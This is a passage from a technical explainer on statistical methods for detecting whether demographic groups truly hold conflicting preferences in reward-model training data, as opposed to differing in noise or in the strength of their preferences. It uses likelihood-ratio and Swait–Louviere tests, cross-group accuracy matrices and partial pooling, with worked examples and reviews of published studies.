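Training on majority votes further raises a model's confidence. One person drawn at random from the example's population would favour A 62% of the time, but a majority of three would favour A 68% of the time, and a majority of five 72%. In the HateXplain study, the classifier trained on majority votes had an average confidence of 0.71 when it was wrong about posts on the hateful–offensive boundary. Training on the full split of votes reduced this to 0.65. A model with a separate output for each of 106 annotators reduced it to 0.50, although averaging so many outputs would tend to lower confidence anyway.

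*Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues, 2024) reports that models trained on aggregated labels have low confidence on items with high disagreement. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite finding above, because a model may be less confident on disputed items than on others and still be overconfident on them. Low confidence can't distinguish an evenly matched conflict from noise, and a confident error may be a mistake about an unusual response rather than a sign of conflict. Distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of scores for each response, is meant to provide a better signal.

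### Errors that recur and errors that group membership removes

Asking the same people again shows which errors are stable. If everyone who chose B, against the model's prediction, chose again with their group's probabilities, 38% would choose B again under shared noise and 39% under unequal intensity. In the conflict case, the figure rises to 58%, because 240 of the 380 people who chose B come from group 2, where the chance of choosing B again is 80%.

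But if individuals never change their minds, the figure is 100% in all three cases, so a high rate of recurrence, like a high τ, doesn't show that the groups disagree. People may also repeat an answer because they remember it.

A more specific sign of conflict is an error rate that doesn't fall with more data but does fall once the model knows the group. In the conflict case, the pooled model is wrong 38% of the time however much data it has, and knowing the group would cut this to 20%. In the other two cases, knowing the group would leave the error rate at 38%, because A is the more popular answer in both groups.

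This works for choices between two options but less well for ratings. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) predicted individual annotators' ratings of text that might target groups such as racial or religious minorities. The average error was 0.87 points using the text alone and 0.77 after adding the annotators' demographics. Adding only an identifier for each annotator didn't help, perhaps because each person had rated just 20 texts on average. The improvement shows that demographic groups rate differently, but it would also occur if one group rated every text slightly higher while ranking the texts in the same order as everyone else.

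### Choosing the worst pairs

A developer looking for conflict will naturally start with the pairs on which the model does worst for a group. Testing the model on those pairs with the same answers used to choose them exaggerates the problem, because the selection favours pairs where the model did badly by chance.

Suppose there are 1,000 pairs without conflict. On every pair, each person has a 62% chance of choosing the option the model scores higher, and 20 people from group 2 judge each pair. By chance, at least 11 of the 20 will choose the other option on about 92 pairs. If the developer selects those pairs, an average of 58% of group 2's choices on them will be for the other option, which looks like a modest but consistent conflict. With new answers to the same 92 pairs, the figure would fall to 38%.

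The remedy is to choose the pairs using one set of answers and test them on another. Ideally the second set comes from different members of the group, since the aim is to learn about the group, not the particular people who judged those pairs. The same applies when picking the worst topic out of fifty or the worst-served group out of sixty.

### Average rewards by group

Some studies of bias compare average rewards between groups. In *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, Song, Yao and colleagues (2025) treated academic fields as social groups. They collected 2,000 paper titles and abstracts from each of eight fields, presented each title as a request for an abstract, and scored the real abstract with eight reward models. Every model's average reward differed significantly between fields, and at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields differed for each model. The paper describes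 this as group unfairness.

A difference in average reward between fields isn't evidence of a preference error. Only score differences within a prompt affect the predicted choices, so adding 5 to every score for economics prompts would leave them all unchanged. A model could rank economists' answers perfectly and still give them the lowest average. The study also has no choices by members of the groups to compare with the rankings. Its headline measure divides the largest gap between fields by the average reward. Because the zero point of the scores is arbitrary, the same gap can look enormous or tiny depending on how far the average is from zero.

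*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) distinguishes a harmless reward gap from a harmful one. The researchers changed only the race or gender in a prompt and scored identical responses under both versions. The reward was about 0.24 higher under the white or male version. The study's training method compares responses only within a prompt, so this constant gap has no effect on it. The gap could matter if a developer compared scores across prompts, for example by keeping only responses above a fixed score. The reward model also gave a bonus to responses written for the version of the prompt it was scoring. That bonus changes the ranking of responses within a prompt, so training would reward the language model for tailoring its answers to race or gender.

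Comparing reward models with opinion surveys comes closer to measuring preferences. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) had seven reward models score the possible answers to 493 American survey questions, turned each model's scores into a distribution of opinions, and compared it with the answers of 60 demographic groups. People from the American South and people with less formal education were closest to the models, and the ordering of the groups was fairly similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

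The result identifies groups whose opinions the models may represent poorly, but the measure combines the direction of opinion with its strength. If a model answers 60% yes, a group that answers 90% yes can be further from it than a group that answers 45% yes, even though only the second group mostly answers no.

The table below shows what to expect from each pattern when there are two groups, two options and no other faults in the model. The percentages come from the worked example, and those for repeats assume that each person wavers at their group's rate.

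| Pattern | Conflict | Unequal intensity | Shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed residuals by group | Opposite signs (+0.18, −0.42) | Opposite signs (+0.03, −0.07) | About zero in both groups |
| Held-out choices against the model's ranking | Over half in one group (20%, 80%) | Under half in both, but unequal (35%, 45%) | Under half in both and equal (38%, 38%) |
| Errors by topic or attribute | On disputed topics, the groups' majorities fall on opposite sides | Larger for one group, but the majorities agree | Most common where the options are close |
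| Calibration within groups | One group's shares fall as the prediction rises, on disputed pairs | Both groups' shares rise, one more slowly | Both groups match the predictions |
| Confident errors | Common in a dissenting group if it is small | Somewhat more common in the less consistent group | No more common in one group than the other |
| People who chose against the model and do so again | 58% | 39% | 38% |
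| Error rate once the model knows the group | Falls from 38% to 20% | Stays at 38%, though predicted shares improve | Stays at 38% |

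## Comparing the pooled model with group-specific models

In the worked example, adding each person's group to the model reduces its errors only when the groups conflict. Developers can look for the same effect in real data by fitting a model that includes group membership and checking how much better it predicts than the pooled model. It can do better by giving more accurate probabilities or by picking the right option more often. Statisticians usually test the probabilities, using the likelihood-ratio test.

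### The likelihood-ratio test

The test starts by assuming that both groups have the same score difference between A and B. It then measures how much better the model fits if each group has its own.

1. Fit the pooled model and record its maximum log-likelihood, which is −664.1 in all three cases.
2. Fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each group and add the two maximum log-likelihoods.
3. Subtract the pooled log-likelihood from this sum and double the result.
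4. Compare the answer with a chi-squared distribution that has one degree of freedom for each extra parameter. Here two score differences replace one, so there is one degree of freedom. If the groups were alike, a value above 3.84 would occur about one time in 20.

In the conflict case, group 1 chose A 560 times and B 140 times, so its log-likelihood is 560 ln 0.8 + 140 ln 0.2 = −350.3. Group 2's log-likelihood is 60 ln 0.2 + 240 ln 0.8 = −150.1, which brings the total to −500.4. The pooled model's log-likelihood is −664.1, so the likelihood-ratio statistic is 2 × (664.1 − 500.4), or about 327.

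| Case | Group 1 | Group 2 | Sum | Test statistic | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Conflict | −350.3 | −150.1 | −500.4 | 327 | Far below 0.001 |
| 2. Shared noise | −464.8 | −199.2 | −664.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3. Unequal intensity | −453.2 | −206.4 | −659.7 | 8.8 | 0.003 |

The test clearly rejects equality under unequal intensity, although both groups prefer A, because it tests for any difference between the groups, including 65% versus 55%. Determining whether the groups conflict requires looking at the fitted score differences, which are +1.39 and −1.39 in the conflict case but +0.62 and +0.20 under unequal intensity. Even the direction of a group's preference can be uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for group 2's 55% runs from about 49% to 61%, so its 300 choices don't quite rule out a slight majority for B.

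The statistic grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, so a large value isn't a sign of conflict either. With shares of 65% and 55%, about 37,000 comparisons would produce the same 327 that 1,000 comparisons produce under conflict. Preference datasets often contain tens of thousands of comparisons, so the test will probably reject equality for almost any two groups.

With more options, there are more parameters to compare. For the six contestants in the Tübingen study, a pooled model has five free scores and two group models have ten between them, so the comparison has five degrees of freedom. Rejecting the pooled model means that at least one score difference varies between the groups, but it does not show which one or in what direction.

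### What a gain in accuracy adds

Accuracy depends only on which option a model ranks first, so differences in intensity don't affect it. As the earlier error rates imply, knowing the group raises accuracy from 62% to 80% in the conflict case and leaves it at 62% in the other two.

For a single pair, the gain from a group that mostly chooses against the pooled ranking is

gain = w(2q − 1),

where w is the group's share of the comparisons and q is the share of its choices that go against the ranking. In the conflict case this is 0.3 × (2 × 0.8 − 1) = 0.18. If group 2 supplied only 5% of the comparisons, the gain would be 3 percentage points, and if it disagreed with group 1 on only one pair in ten, 0.3 points. A developer could easily dismiss that as chance. Accuracy for group 2 alone would still rise from 20% to 80% on the disputed pairs, so it makes sense to report the gain by group and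 by topic as well as overall.

### The cross-group matrix

The likelihood-ratio test doesn't apply to neural reward models because developers usually stop training before the likelihood reaches its maximum, and the number of weights is a poor measure of how much flexibility a second network adds. Comparing the models on held-out data avoids both problems.

The developer sets aside some people from each group for testing, then uses the remaining people's choices to train one pooled model and one model for each group. Every model then predicts the held-out choices of every group, and the accuracies form a matrix. With unlimited data, the worked example gives these results, written as accuracy on group 1 / accuracy on group 2.

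| Model | Conflict | Unequal intensity | Shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 80% / 20% | 65% / 55% | 62% / 62% |
| Trained on group 1 | 80% / 20% | 65% / 55% | 62% / 62% |
| Trained on group 2 | 20% / 80% | 65% / 55% | 62% / 62% |

The useful comparison is between different models on the same group's choices, because one group may be easier to predict. Under unequal intensity, every model does 10 points better on group 1, regardless of whose choices it was trained on.

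Real groups agree about most things, so the contrast will be weaker than in the table. If two groups conflict on 20% of pairs, and everyone chooses their group's favourite 80% of the time, each group's own model will predict its choices with 80% accuracy and the other group's model with 68%. The test is whether each model predicts its own group better than the other model does. If one model does better on both groups, its training data were probably cleaner or more plentiful. The classifiers in *Whose Preferences?* failed this test because they did not clearly do best on the groups whose data they were trained on.

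When the two group models rank pairs in opposite ways, held-out choices from each group can help distinguish a real conflict from a model error. If the groups conflict on those pairs, each group's choices will match its own model's ranking more than half the time. If one model is wrong, both groups' choices will favour the other model's ranking.

Computing the average log-likelihood for each cell of the matrix also helps. Under unequal intensity, group 1's choices have an average log-likelihood of −0.647 under its own model and −0.668 under group 2's model, though both models predict those choices with the same accuracy. A gain in likelihood without a gain in accuracy suggests that the groups differ in the strength or consistency of their preferences.

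### Group models in two experiments with built-in disagreement

*PAFO* reports results close to a cross-group matrix. The researchers took a personalised reward model trained on all users and trained it further on only the minority's choices. They used two datasets: Personal-LLM, whose users are simulated by blending existing reward models, and DSP, where the researchers assigned each user one of five preference types. The table also includes their ordinary pooled model for comparison.

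| Model | DSP minority | DSP majority | Personal-LLM minority | Personal-LLM majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooled model | 31.5% | 78.8% | 56.7% | 87.9% |
| Personalised model, all users | 69.7% | 78.4% | 70.3% | 89.3% |
| Same model, further trained on the minority | 82.7% | 49.4% | 86.7% | 74.5% |

Further training helped the minority and hurt the majority on both datasets, as one would expect if their preferences differ. But the researchers built those differences into the groups. On Personal-LLM, they defined the minority as the 15% of users whose preferences had the least support among the others. A network trained on a narrow set of examples can also forget what it learned before, which might explain some of the majority's losses. Further training on an equally large random set of users would show how much forgetting contributed.

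Chakraborty and colleagues varied the size of the groups instead. Besides running the film-review simulation, they instructed GPT-4 to play two groups of annotators with contrasting preferences. They then trained a pooled reward model on different mixtures of the two groups' preferences.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy on majority | Accuracy on minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
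| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Only the mixture changed when accuracy fell from 70% to 42%, so noise in the minority's answers can't explain the fall. A shortage of minority examples could reduce accuracy towards 50%, but accuracy reliably below 50% suggests that the model learned the wrong ranking from the majority's examples. Whether 42% is reliably below 50% depends on the size of the test. All the accuracies are multiples of 0.4 points, which would fit 250 test choices per group and a margin of error of about six points.

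The 1:1 row also suggests that the groups agreed more than their instructions might imply. If both groups judged the same test pairs, the pooled model must have been right for only one of them on each pair where they chose differently. Its accuracies of 67% and 70% would then mean that the groups agreed on at least 37% of the pairs.

The paper's proposed method uses a separate reward model for each group and trains the language model to raise the reward of whichever group is worst off. GPT-4 compared the resulting answers with those of the original language model on 50 prompts. For the same two groups, the new answers won 57.5% and 60.0% of the time, while answers from a language model trained on the 10:1 pooled rewards won 55.1% and 45.1% of the time. With 50 prompts, the margin of error on each figure is about 14 points. The method changes both the reward models and the training objective,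 so the result doesn't isolate the benefit of knowing the groups.

### What the impossibility theorem assumes

Chakraborty and colleagues' main theoretical result, which they call an impossibility theorem, is that a language model trained on one pooled reward model must fall short of the best model for at least one group. People often cite this result as a reason to expect pooled models to fail. Its assumptions don't require the groups to conflict.

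The theorem assumes unlimited data and scores that are weighted sums of bounded features. It also assumes that each group follows a Bradley–Terry model with its own weights. The proof sets the pooled model's prediction equal to the weighted average of the groups' choices on every pair. Shirali and colleagues showed that a Bradley–Terry model generally can't match that average on every pair when there are more than two options.

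The remaining condition is that one group must be further from some reference group than any other group is. With only two groups, this is true whenever they differ. Distance here means total variation distance, which for a single pair is the difference between the two groups' shares. It is 0.60 in the conflict case, 0.10 under unequal intensity and 0 under shared noise.

Like the likelihood-ratio test, the theorem applies to any difference between the groups' preferences, including unequal intensity. The training objective in the theorem includes a penalty for moving away from the original language model, and a stronger preference justifies moving further. A model trained only for group 1, which chooses A 65% of the time, would therefore give the short answer somewhat more often than one trained on the pooled 62%. This difference is a shortfall for group 1, even though the groups agree about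 which answer is better.

### What can mislead the comparison

In the worked example, group 2's model learns from 300 comparisons and the pooled model from 1,000. This handicaps group 2's model, so the comparison can miss a real conflict. Training another pooled model on 300 comparisons from the full mixture, about 210 from group 1 and 90 from group 2, removes the handicap. If group 2's model predicts group 2's preferences better than this smaller pooled model does, then group 2's examples are more informative about those preferences than typical examples from the mixture. The full pooled model is still worth including because it is the one a developer would use.

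**Different prompts.** In an earlier example, two groups agreed on every prompt but chose the short answer 74% and 26% of the time because they asked different types of question. With 700 comparisons from group 1 and 300 from group 2, a pooled model that ignores the prompt would be right about 60% of the time. Adding the group would raise this to 74%, even though the groups' preferences don't conflict. A pooled model given the type of question would be right 80% of the time, and adding the group would not improve its accuracy.

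A reward model receives the prompt as input, but a group model may still have an advantage because it was trained on the subjects its group asks about. The best control is to test all the models on pairs that members of both groups judged. PRISM has no such pairs, so a developer using it can only match the groups by topic and treat any remaining gain with caution.

**Many answers from one person.** The likelihood-ratio test treats the 1,000 choices as independent. Suppose that 50 people made 20 choices each. Two choices by the same person will usually be more alike than two choices by different members of the group, so the 1,000 choices contain less information than they seem to. A common rough correction divides the test statistic by

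1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of choices per person and ρ is the correlation between choices by the same person within a group. If ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 2.9. The statistic for unequal intensity drops from 8.8 to 3.0, and p rises from 0.003 to about 0.08. If everybody always gave the same answer, ρ would be 1 and the statistic would drop to 0.44. The conflict case would survive even that, with a statistic of about 16.

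Repeated answers also make held-out results less reliable. When the same people appear in training and testing, a group model can learn their individual habits, perhaps recognising them by how they write prompts. Splitting the data by person tests whether any gain carries over to other members of the group.

**Dataset artefacts.** Reward models can also learn from how researchers assembled the data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained the same small reward model on 25 overlapping subsets of PRISM and did the same with a second dataset, Community Alignment. They split the data by user, so that each comparison was in the training data for 20 models and held out from the other five. The difference between the two sets of predictions showed how much the models gained from training on that comparison.

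The answers in PRISM came from 21 language models, and how well the reward models did depended strongly on which one wrote the answers. The reward models had learned to associate certain language models' styles with being preferred, and had to memorise the exceptions. If two groups happened to see answers from different language models, a group-specific model could gain accuracy from this shortcut alone.

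The Community Alignment result is more relevant to comparing groups. The reward models did much worse on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education, which looks like evidence that this group has different preferences. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in the group's English proficiency or in the topics it discussed. The biggest difference was that almost everyone in the group had joined in a second recruitment wave, which the dataset's creators had designed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the recruitment wave. That is plausible, but education and recruitment overlap so closely that it is hard to rule out a real difference between education groups. A comparison with better-educated people from the same wave would be more convincing, if there were enough of them.

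The study found some signs of conflict. On PRISM comparisons about controversial political topics, the reward models did only moderately well, whether or not they had trained on those comparisons. The researchers tentatively attribute this to users with different political views preferring different answers, but they couldn't check this directly without shared pairs.

### Random pseudo-groups

Even with these precautions, two models trained on different people will disagree somewhat by chance. To measure this, the developer can shuffle the group labels among people, keeping the groups the same size, and repeat the whole comparison. With 50 people split 35 to 15, each shuffle would randomly assign 35 people to group 1 and 15 to group 2, keeping each person's choices together. The gain from the real groups should be clearly larger than the gains from the shuffled groups.

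This control accounts for both small training sets and repeated answers, because the pseudo-groups have them too. It also gives a p-value without relying on a chi-squared distribution. If the real gain is larger than the gains from 19 shuffles, p is 1/20, or 0.05. Training 19 extra pairs of large reward models takes a lot of compute, but a developer can keep the network fixed and refit only its last layer for each shuffle, as long as they do the same for the real groups.

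Comparing real groups with pseudo-groups doesn't control for differences in prompts or recruitment, because shuffling spreads those differences evenly over the pseudo-groups while the real groups keep them. Shuffling only among people from the same recruitment wave would help with the recruitment differences. If the developer chose the real groups by looking at people's preferences, as in the Personal-LLM experiment, the developer has to repeat that selection for each shuffle, or the comparison will be biased toward the real groups.

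### When the group model loses

If a group-specific model predicts worse than the pooled model, the groups may still disagree. Suppose group 2 prefers the same option as everyone else in 90% of pairs and the opposite option in the other 10%, and people choose their group's preferred option 80% of the time. A good pooled model will correctly predict 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% of group 2's choices. With enough data, a model trained only on group 2 would reach 80%. If limited data lowers its accuracy by 8 points, to 72%, it will predict worse than the pooled model, even though the pooled model gets group 2's preference backwards in 10% of pairs.

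Partial pooling is a compromise between the two models. It fits the groups jointly, so that each has its own parameters but these are drawn towards a common value. In a standard version, the estimate for a group is

ω × (the group's own estimate) + (1 − ω) × (the pooled estimate), with ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

Here V is the sampling variance of the group's own estimate, and τ² is the variance of the true values across groups. (This τ² is unrelated to τ, the measure of disagreement between individuals.) A group with little data has a large V, so its weighted estimate stays close to the pooled one. As the group gets more data, ω approaches 1.

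If a group made 20 choices and chose B in 12 of them, its own score difference is −0.41. With a pooled difference of 0.49 and τ² = 0.25, V is about 0.21 and ω about 0.55, so the combined estimate is almost exactly zero. With 200 choices in the same proportion, ω rises to 0.92 and the estimate becomes −0.34, which favours B. Partial pooling usually predicts better than full pooling or separate models, but it can hide a small group's reversed preference until there is enough evidence for it.

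### Partial pooling with real people

The method in Raj (2026), *PEBS*, applies this formula to 1,394 real PRISM users. It takes the score from a shared reward model and converts it into a predicted rating from 0 to 100:

rating = slope × reward + offset,

with a slope and an offset for each person, both drawn towards the average. One person may use only the top of the scale while another spreads ratings across all of it.

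Fitting one line, with the same slope and offset for everybody, gave a typical prediction error of 25.5 points. Partial pooling reduced this to 23.3, a drop of 8.6%, and fitting each person separately reduced it to 23.7. Separate fits needed about 20 ratings per person to match the common line, while partial pooling beat it with as few as five. When Raj fitted the partially pooled model to people's earlier ratings and tested it on later ones, the improvement over the common line was still 7.6%, so the differences between people were fairly stable.

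Most of this gain came from the offsets, which reduced the error by about 7.5% when adjusted alone. An offset raises or lowers all of a person's ratings equally, so people's ratings can differ consistently even when they agree about which response is better. Neither an offset nor a positive slope can change the order of a person's ratings, and Raj proves that accuracy on pairs must therefore stay the same as long as the slopes are positive. Accuracy did stay the same, at 68.3%, although the average log-likelihood of the held-out choices improved by 5.7%.

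This is the pattern expected from unequal intensity, but it doesn't rule out conflict. The method can represent a reversed preference only as a negative slope, meaning that a person's ratings fall as the reward rises. After partial pooling, only one of the 1,394 people had a negative slope. But someone who disagreed with the reward model about politics and agreed with it about everything else would normally still have a positive slope. The study also checked whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or English fluency explained the differences. Only gender had a statistically reliable effect, and it accounted for less than 2% of the variation in offsets.

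Accuracy on pairs can improve if the personal part of the model is more flexible. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared pooled, separate and partly shared reward models on three datasets. The partly shared model gives each user a learned vector and trains on a mixture of two losses, one computed with this vector and one computed without any information about the user. These are the average accuracies with the largest training sets.

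| Dataset | Users | Pooled | Separate | Partly shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit TL;DR | 5 real annotators | 64% | 62% | 68% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 simulated users | 74% | 86% | 88% |
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated users | 49% | 80% | 86% |

The gains on the simulated users do reflect conflict, but only because the datasets' creators built it in. P-SOUPS gives its users opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, so these preferences largely cancel out in a pooled model.

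The TL;DR annotators were real people who judged summaries of Reddit posts. At least one of the five disagreed with the others on 49% of the pairs, but each matched the majority vote 81% to 87% of the time. The separate models scored two points lower than the pooled model, so a developer who ran only this comparison might have concluded that the annotators wanted the same thing. In another experiment, which started from an already trained reward model, the separate models scored two points higher, 65% to 63%, so differences this small evidently depend on the set-up.

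The partly shared model's four-point lead is better evidence that the annotators ranked some summaries differently. It isn't conclusive, because the model's training settings also differed from the pooled model's. Retraining it with the annotators' identities shuffled would show how much of the lead depended on knowing who was choosing. Dong and colleagues list the TL;DR annotators' consistency as unknown, so it is also unclear how much of the annotators' disagreement would recur.

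The model with the best average accuracy wasn't always the best for the most unusual user. One simulated user in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority vote only 33% of the time. The pooled model predicted this user's choices correctly 35% of the time, a separate model 71%, and the partly shared model 57%. Sharing information with seven users whose preferences mostly differed had pulled the partly shared model towards theirs.

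How much to share also depends on the amount of data. Mukherjee and colleagues learn a set of common traits from everyone's choices, then give each group its own weights on those traits. In theory, the estimation error then shrinks with the square root of the total number of comparisons, rather than the number from that group alone. They tested this on school maths problems with two constructed groups, a majority that mainly wanted brief answers and a minority that mainly wanted guiding questions. Both groups also gave some weight to correctness.

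When the minority supplied 5% of the data, its average reward was 0.29 with shared traits and 0.14 with separate reward models. At 20%, the separate models were slightly ahead, 0.30 to 0.27. The point at which they overtake is uncertain because their results didn't improve steadily with the minority's share of the data, and were already 0.24 at just 1%. Both methods use known group membership, and the experiment doesn't include a pooled model, so neither method's lead is evidence of conflict.

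## Separating opposed preferences from unequal noise

The likelihood-ratio test can find a difference between two groups with the same tastes if one group answers more randomly. Researchers who study travel and consumer choices ran into this problem, and in 1993 Swait and Louviere published a test that allows for it. Their test checks whether multiplying one group's coefficients by a single positive number gives the other's.

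### Why coefficients mix taste with noise

Suppose people value a response by a weighted sum of its features, x, with weights β that represent their tastes. Each judgement also includes some random error. The model is then

P(A over B) = σ(λ[β·x(A) − β·x(B)]),

where λ is the scale. The larger the error, the smaller the scale. Choices reveal only the product λβ, because doubling every taste and halving the scale leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Software usually sets λ to 1, but as Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, point out, that is only a convention, and the fitted coefficients are still taste multiplied by scale.

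A group can have a small scale without choosing carelessly. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, describe the error as everything that affects a person's choice but isn't in the model. A group that cares a lot about humour will look noisy in a model that doesn't measure humour, and so will a group that cares only half as much about every feature.

Here are the coefficients of three new groups. The percentages show how many people in each group would choose a response with the feature over an otherwise identical one without it.

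| Feature of the response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers the question directly | 2 (88%) | 1 (73%) | 1 (73%) |
| Cites a source | 1 (73%) | 0.5 (62%) | 0.5 (62%) |
| Is long | −1 (27%) | −0.5 (38%) | +0.5 (62%) |

Group 2's coefficients are half of group 1's, so the two groups could have identical tastes and differ only in scale. Both groups favor the same option in every pair, because halving a score difference doesn't change its sign. Groups 1 and 3 can't differ only in scale, because the first two coefficients require a scale of 0.5 and the third requires −0.5, but a scale is always positive.

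Groups 1 and 3 still agree about many responses. If a long response answers the question and a short one doesn't, 73% of group 1 and 82% of group 3 will choose the long one. The groups conflict only when length determines which response they choose.

A reversed sign rules out a pure scale difference, but groups can also conflict when their corresponding coefficients all have the same signs. For example, a fourth group with coefficients of 1, 0.5 and −1.5 would want direct answers and dislike length, as group 1 does. But it would dislike length more than it wants a direct answer, so only 38% of the group would choose the long, direct response.

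### The Swait–Louviere test

Sawtooth Software's *Statistical Testing*, a textbook chapter on analysing choice experiments, explains the procedure with the example of Poles and Belgians who may share the same preferences but answer with different consistency. It requires four fits:

1. Fit the first group alone and record its maximum log-likelihood, L₁.
2. Do the same for the second group to get L₂.
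3. Fit both groups together with common tastes but a free relative scale. In practice, this means multiplying the second group's features by a positive constant, refitting, and trying other constants until the log-likelihood stops improving. Call the result L(scale).
4. Fit both groups together with common tastes and equal scale to get L(pooled).

The first test compares the separate fits with the fit that has common tastes and a free scale:

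A = 2[L₁ + L₂ − L(scale)].

If A is too large, the groups' tastes differ and the procedure stops. Otherwise, the second test checks whether they have the same scale:

B = 2[L(scale) − L(pooled)].

The degrees of freedom equal the difference in the number of parameters between the two fits being compared, as in the ordinary test, which Bierlaire sets out in *Testing*. With K features, the separate fits have 2K coefficients, while the fit with common tastes and a free scale has K coefficients and one relative scale, or K + 1 parameters. A therefore has 2K − (K + 1) = K − 1 degrees of freedom. B has one, so together they have K, the same as the ordinary test.

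Sawtooth Software instead gives K + 1 degrees of freedom for A, which appears to be a mistake. Davis and colleagues use K − 1 in their worked tests. The difference matters most when there are few features. With three features, the 5% cut-off is 5.99 for two degrees of freedom but 9.49 for four, so using K + 1 makes it easier to miss a real difference in taste.

Counting parameters also shows why the earlier example with one short and one long answer couldn't separate taste from scale. It had only one score difference, so K − 1 is zero. A relative scale of 0.32 turns group 1's difference of 0.62 into group 2's 0.20, and there is no second difference to test whether the groups differ only in scale.

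Now suppose each of the three new groups makes 200 choices on each of three pairs, and the two options in each pair differ in only one feature. If the observed shares exactly match the expected shares, the tests give these results.

| Groups compared | Ordinary test (cut-off 7.81) | A: same tastes? (cut-off 5.99) | B: same scale? (cut-off 3.84) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 25.5 | 0 | 25.5 |
| 1 and 3 | 71.8 | 34.6 | Not applicable |

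The ordinary test rejects the pooled model in both rows. Under the Swait–Louviere test, scale explains the whole difference between groups 1 and 2, but groups 1 and 3 have different tastes. If groups 1 and 3 are assumed to share tastes, the best-fitting relative scale is about 0.36, which implies that group 3 dislikes long responses, although it actually likes them.

There is no point in calculating B for groups 1 and 3, which would be about 37, because a relative scale only has a clear meaning if the tastes are the same. Sawtooth Software notes that the procedure can therefore never show that both tastes and scale differ. After rejecting common tastes, a researcher can test individual coefficients. As with the ordinary test, repeated answers from the same people make these statistics too large.

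### Plotting one group's coefficients against the other's

A plot of the same comparison shows each feature as a point, with group 1's coefficient on the horizontal axis and the other group's on the vertical. For groups 1 and 2, the points (2, 1), (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5) lie on a straight line through the origin, and the line's slope, 0.5, is the relative scale. For groups 1 and 3, the first two points are the same but the third is (−1, +0.5), in the upper-left quadrant.

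Points in the upper-left or lower-right quadrant suggest conflict because the groups' coefficients have opposite signs. A point in one of the other two quadrants but well off the line means the groups make different trade-offs. The fourth group, with its stronger dislike of length, would produce such a point at (−1, −1.5).

When the points represent options, such as the contestants in the Tübingen study, rather than features, their positions depend on which option the researcher fixed at zero. It therefore helps to compare the points with each other. If the line joining two points slopes downwards, the groups rank those two options in opposite orders, even if both points are in the same quadrant.

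Real coefficients have sampling error, so the plot needs error bars on both axes. Davis and colleagues report a survey in which 52 members of Chilean fishing organisations picked the most and least important reasons for not monitoring the areas they manage. After adjusting for the opposite direction of the two questions, the "most" and "least" answers should give the same preferences. Two of the six coefficients instead had opposite signs, including one that was +0.69 from the "most" answers and −0.16 from the "least" answers. A was 6.39 with five degrees of freedom (p = 0.27), so chance could account for the reversals. B was about 16, which suggests that the fishers were less consistent when choosing the least important reason.

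### Groups that pass the test for the wrong reason

Passing the first test doesn't prove that groups have the same tastes. In one of Davis and colleagues' examples, 318 people chose between ways of compensating for damage to marine wildlife. The researchers picked out 68 people who seemed to be choosing at random and compared them with the other 250. Four of the five coefficients had opposite signs in the two groups, but the test didn't reject common tastes (A = 8.34, four degrees of freedom, p = 0.08). This was because the model gave the 68 people a relative scale of 0.00000002, which shrinks every preference to almost zero.

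The common-tastes model treated these people as having no detectable preferences. An estimated scale near zero is therefore a reason to check whether the group's own coefficients predict its choices better than chance. Here they didn't clearly do so (p = 0.14). Opposite tastes would also push the scale to zero, because a positive scale can't reverse the coefficients and zero is the closest it can get. But with enough data, the group's own coefficients would then clearly predict better than chance. If group 2 in the example had coefficients of −1, −0.5 and +0.5, A would be about 69.

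In a second example, the difference in preferences is harder to detect. Davis and colleagues simulated two groups of 5,000 people choosing between options with four features. The first group cared about all four. The second cared about only two of them and also chose more randomly. The data fit the assumption of common tastes almost perfectly (p = 0.9995), with a relative scale of 0.32. The first group's coefficient for the first feature was 0.12, so multiplying by the relative scale predicted about 0.04 for the second group. The second group's estimate was 0.03, which is consistent with both 0.04 and the true value of zero.

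Noise makes this mistake more likely because it shrinks a group's coefficients, so the test needs more data to distinguish a weak preference from indifference or a mild reversal. Davis and colleagues recommend reporting each group's scale and the coefficients rescaled to that group. In the simulation, a researcher who reported only the first group's coefficients would conclude that everyone cared about all four features.

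Many researchers don't examine scale. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* is a systematic review of 28 choice experiments. Researchers looked for differences in preferences in 20 of them, but reported an analysis of differences in scale in only one.

### The dispute over individual scale

The test compares known groups, but choice modellers often want to know how individuals vary. They usually use mixed logit, in which each person has their own coefficients, drawn from an estimated distribution. Louviere and colleagues argued that much of the variation found this way reflects differences in scale, meaning that some people choose more randomly than others.

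Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, proposed a model that includes both kinds of variation. In its simplest version, person n's coefficients are

θ(n) = α(n) × [average tastes + person n's deviations],

where α(n) is a positive random scale. They tried it on ten choice experiments, on subjects including medical tests, mobile phones and pizza delivery. According to two statistical criteria that penalise extra parameters, a model with random scale was best in all ten. In three of them, the best model had random scale and no other variation in tastes. Allowing for scale helped the models describe people who chose almost at random as well as people who let one feature decide nearly everything. It also accounted for more of the improvement in fit in the medical and mobile-phone experiments than in the others, which might be because those choices were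 more complicated.

Hess and Rose accept that people probably differ in scale but argue that a model with a separate random scale can't measure this difference. If one person has twice the scale of another, all of that person's coefficients are twice as large. An ordinary mixed logit can already represent this by letting the coefficients vary together across people. Adding a random scale makes the distribution of coefficients more flexible, which may improve the fit whatever the reason people differ.

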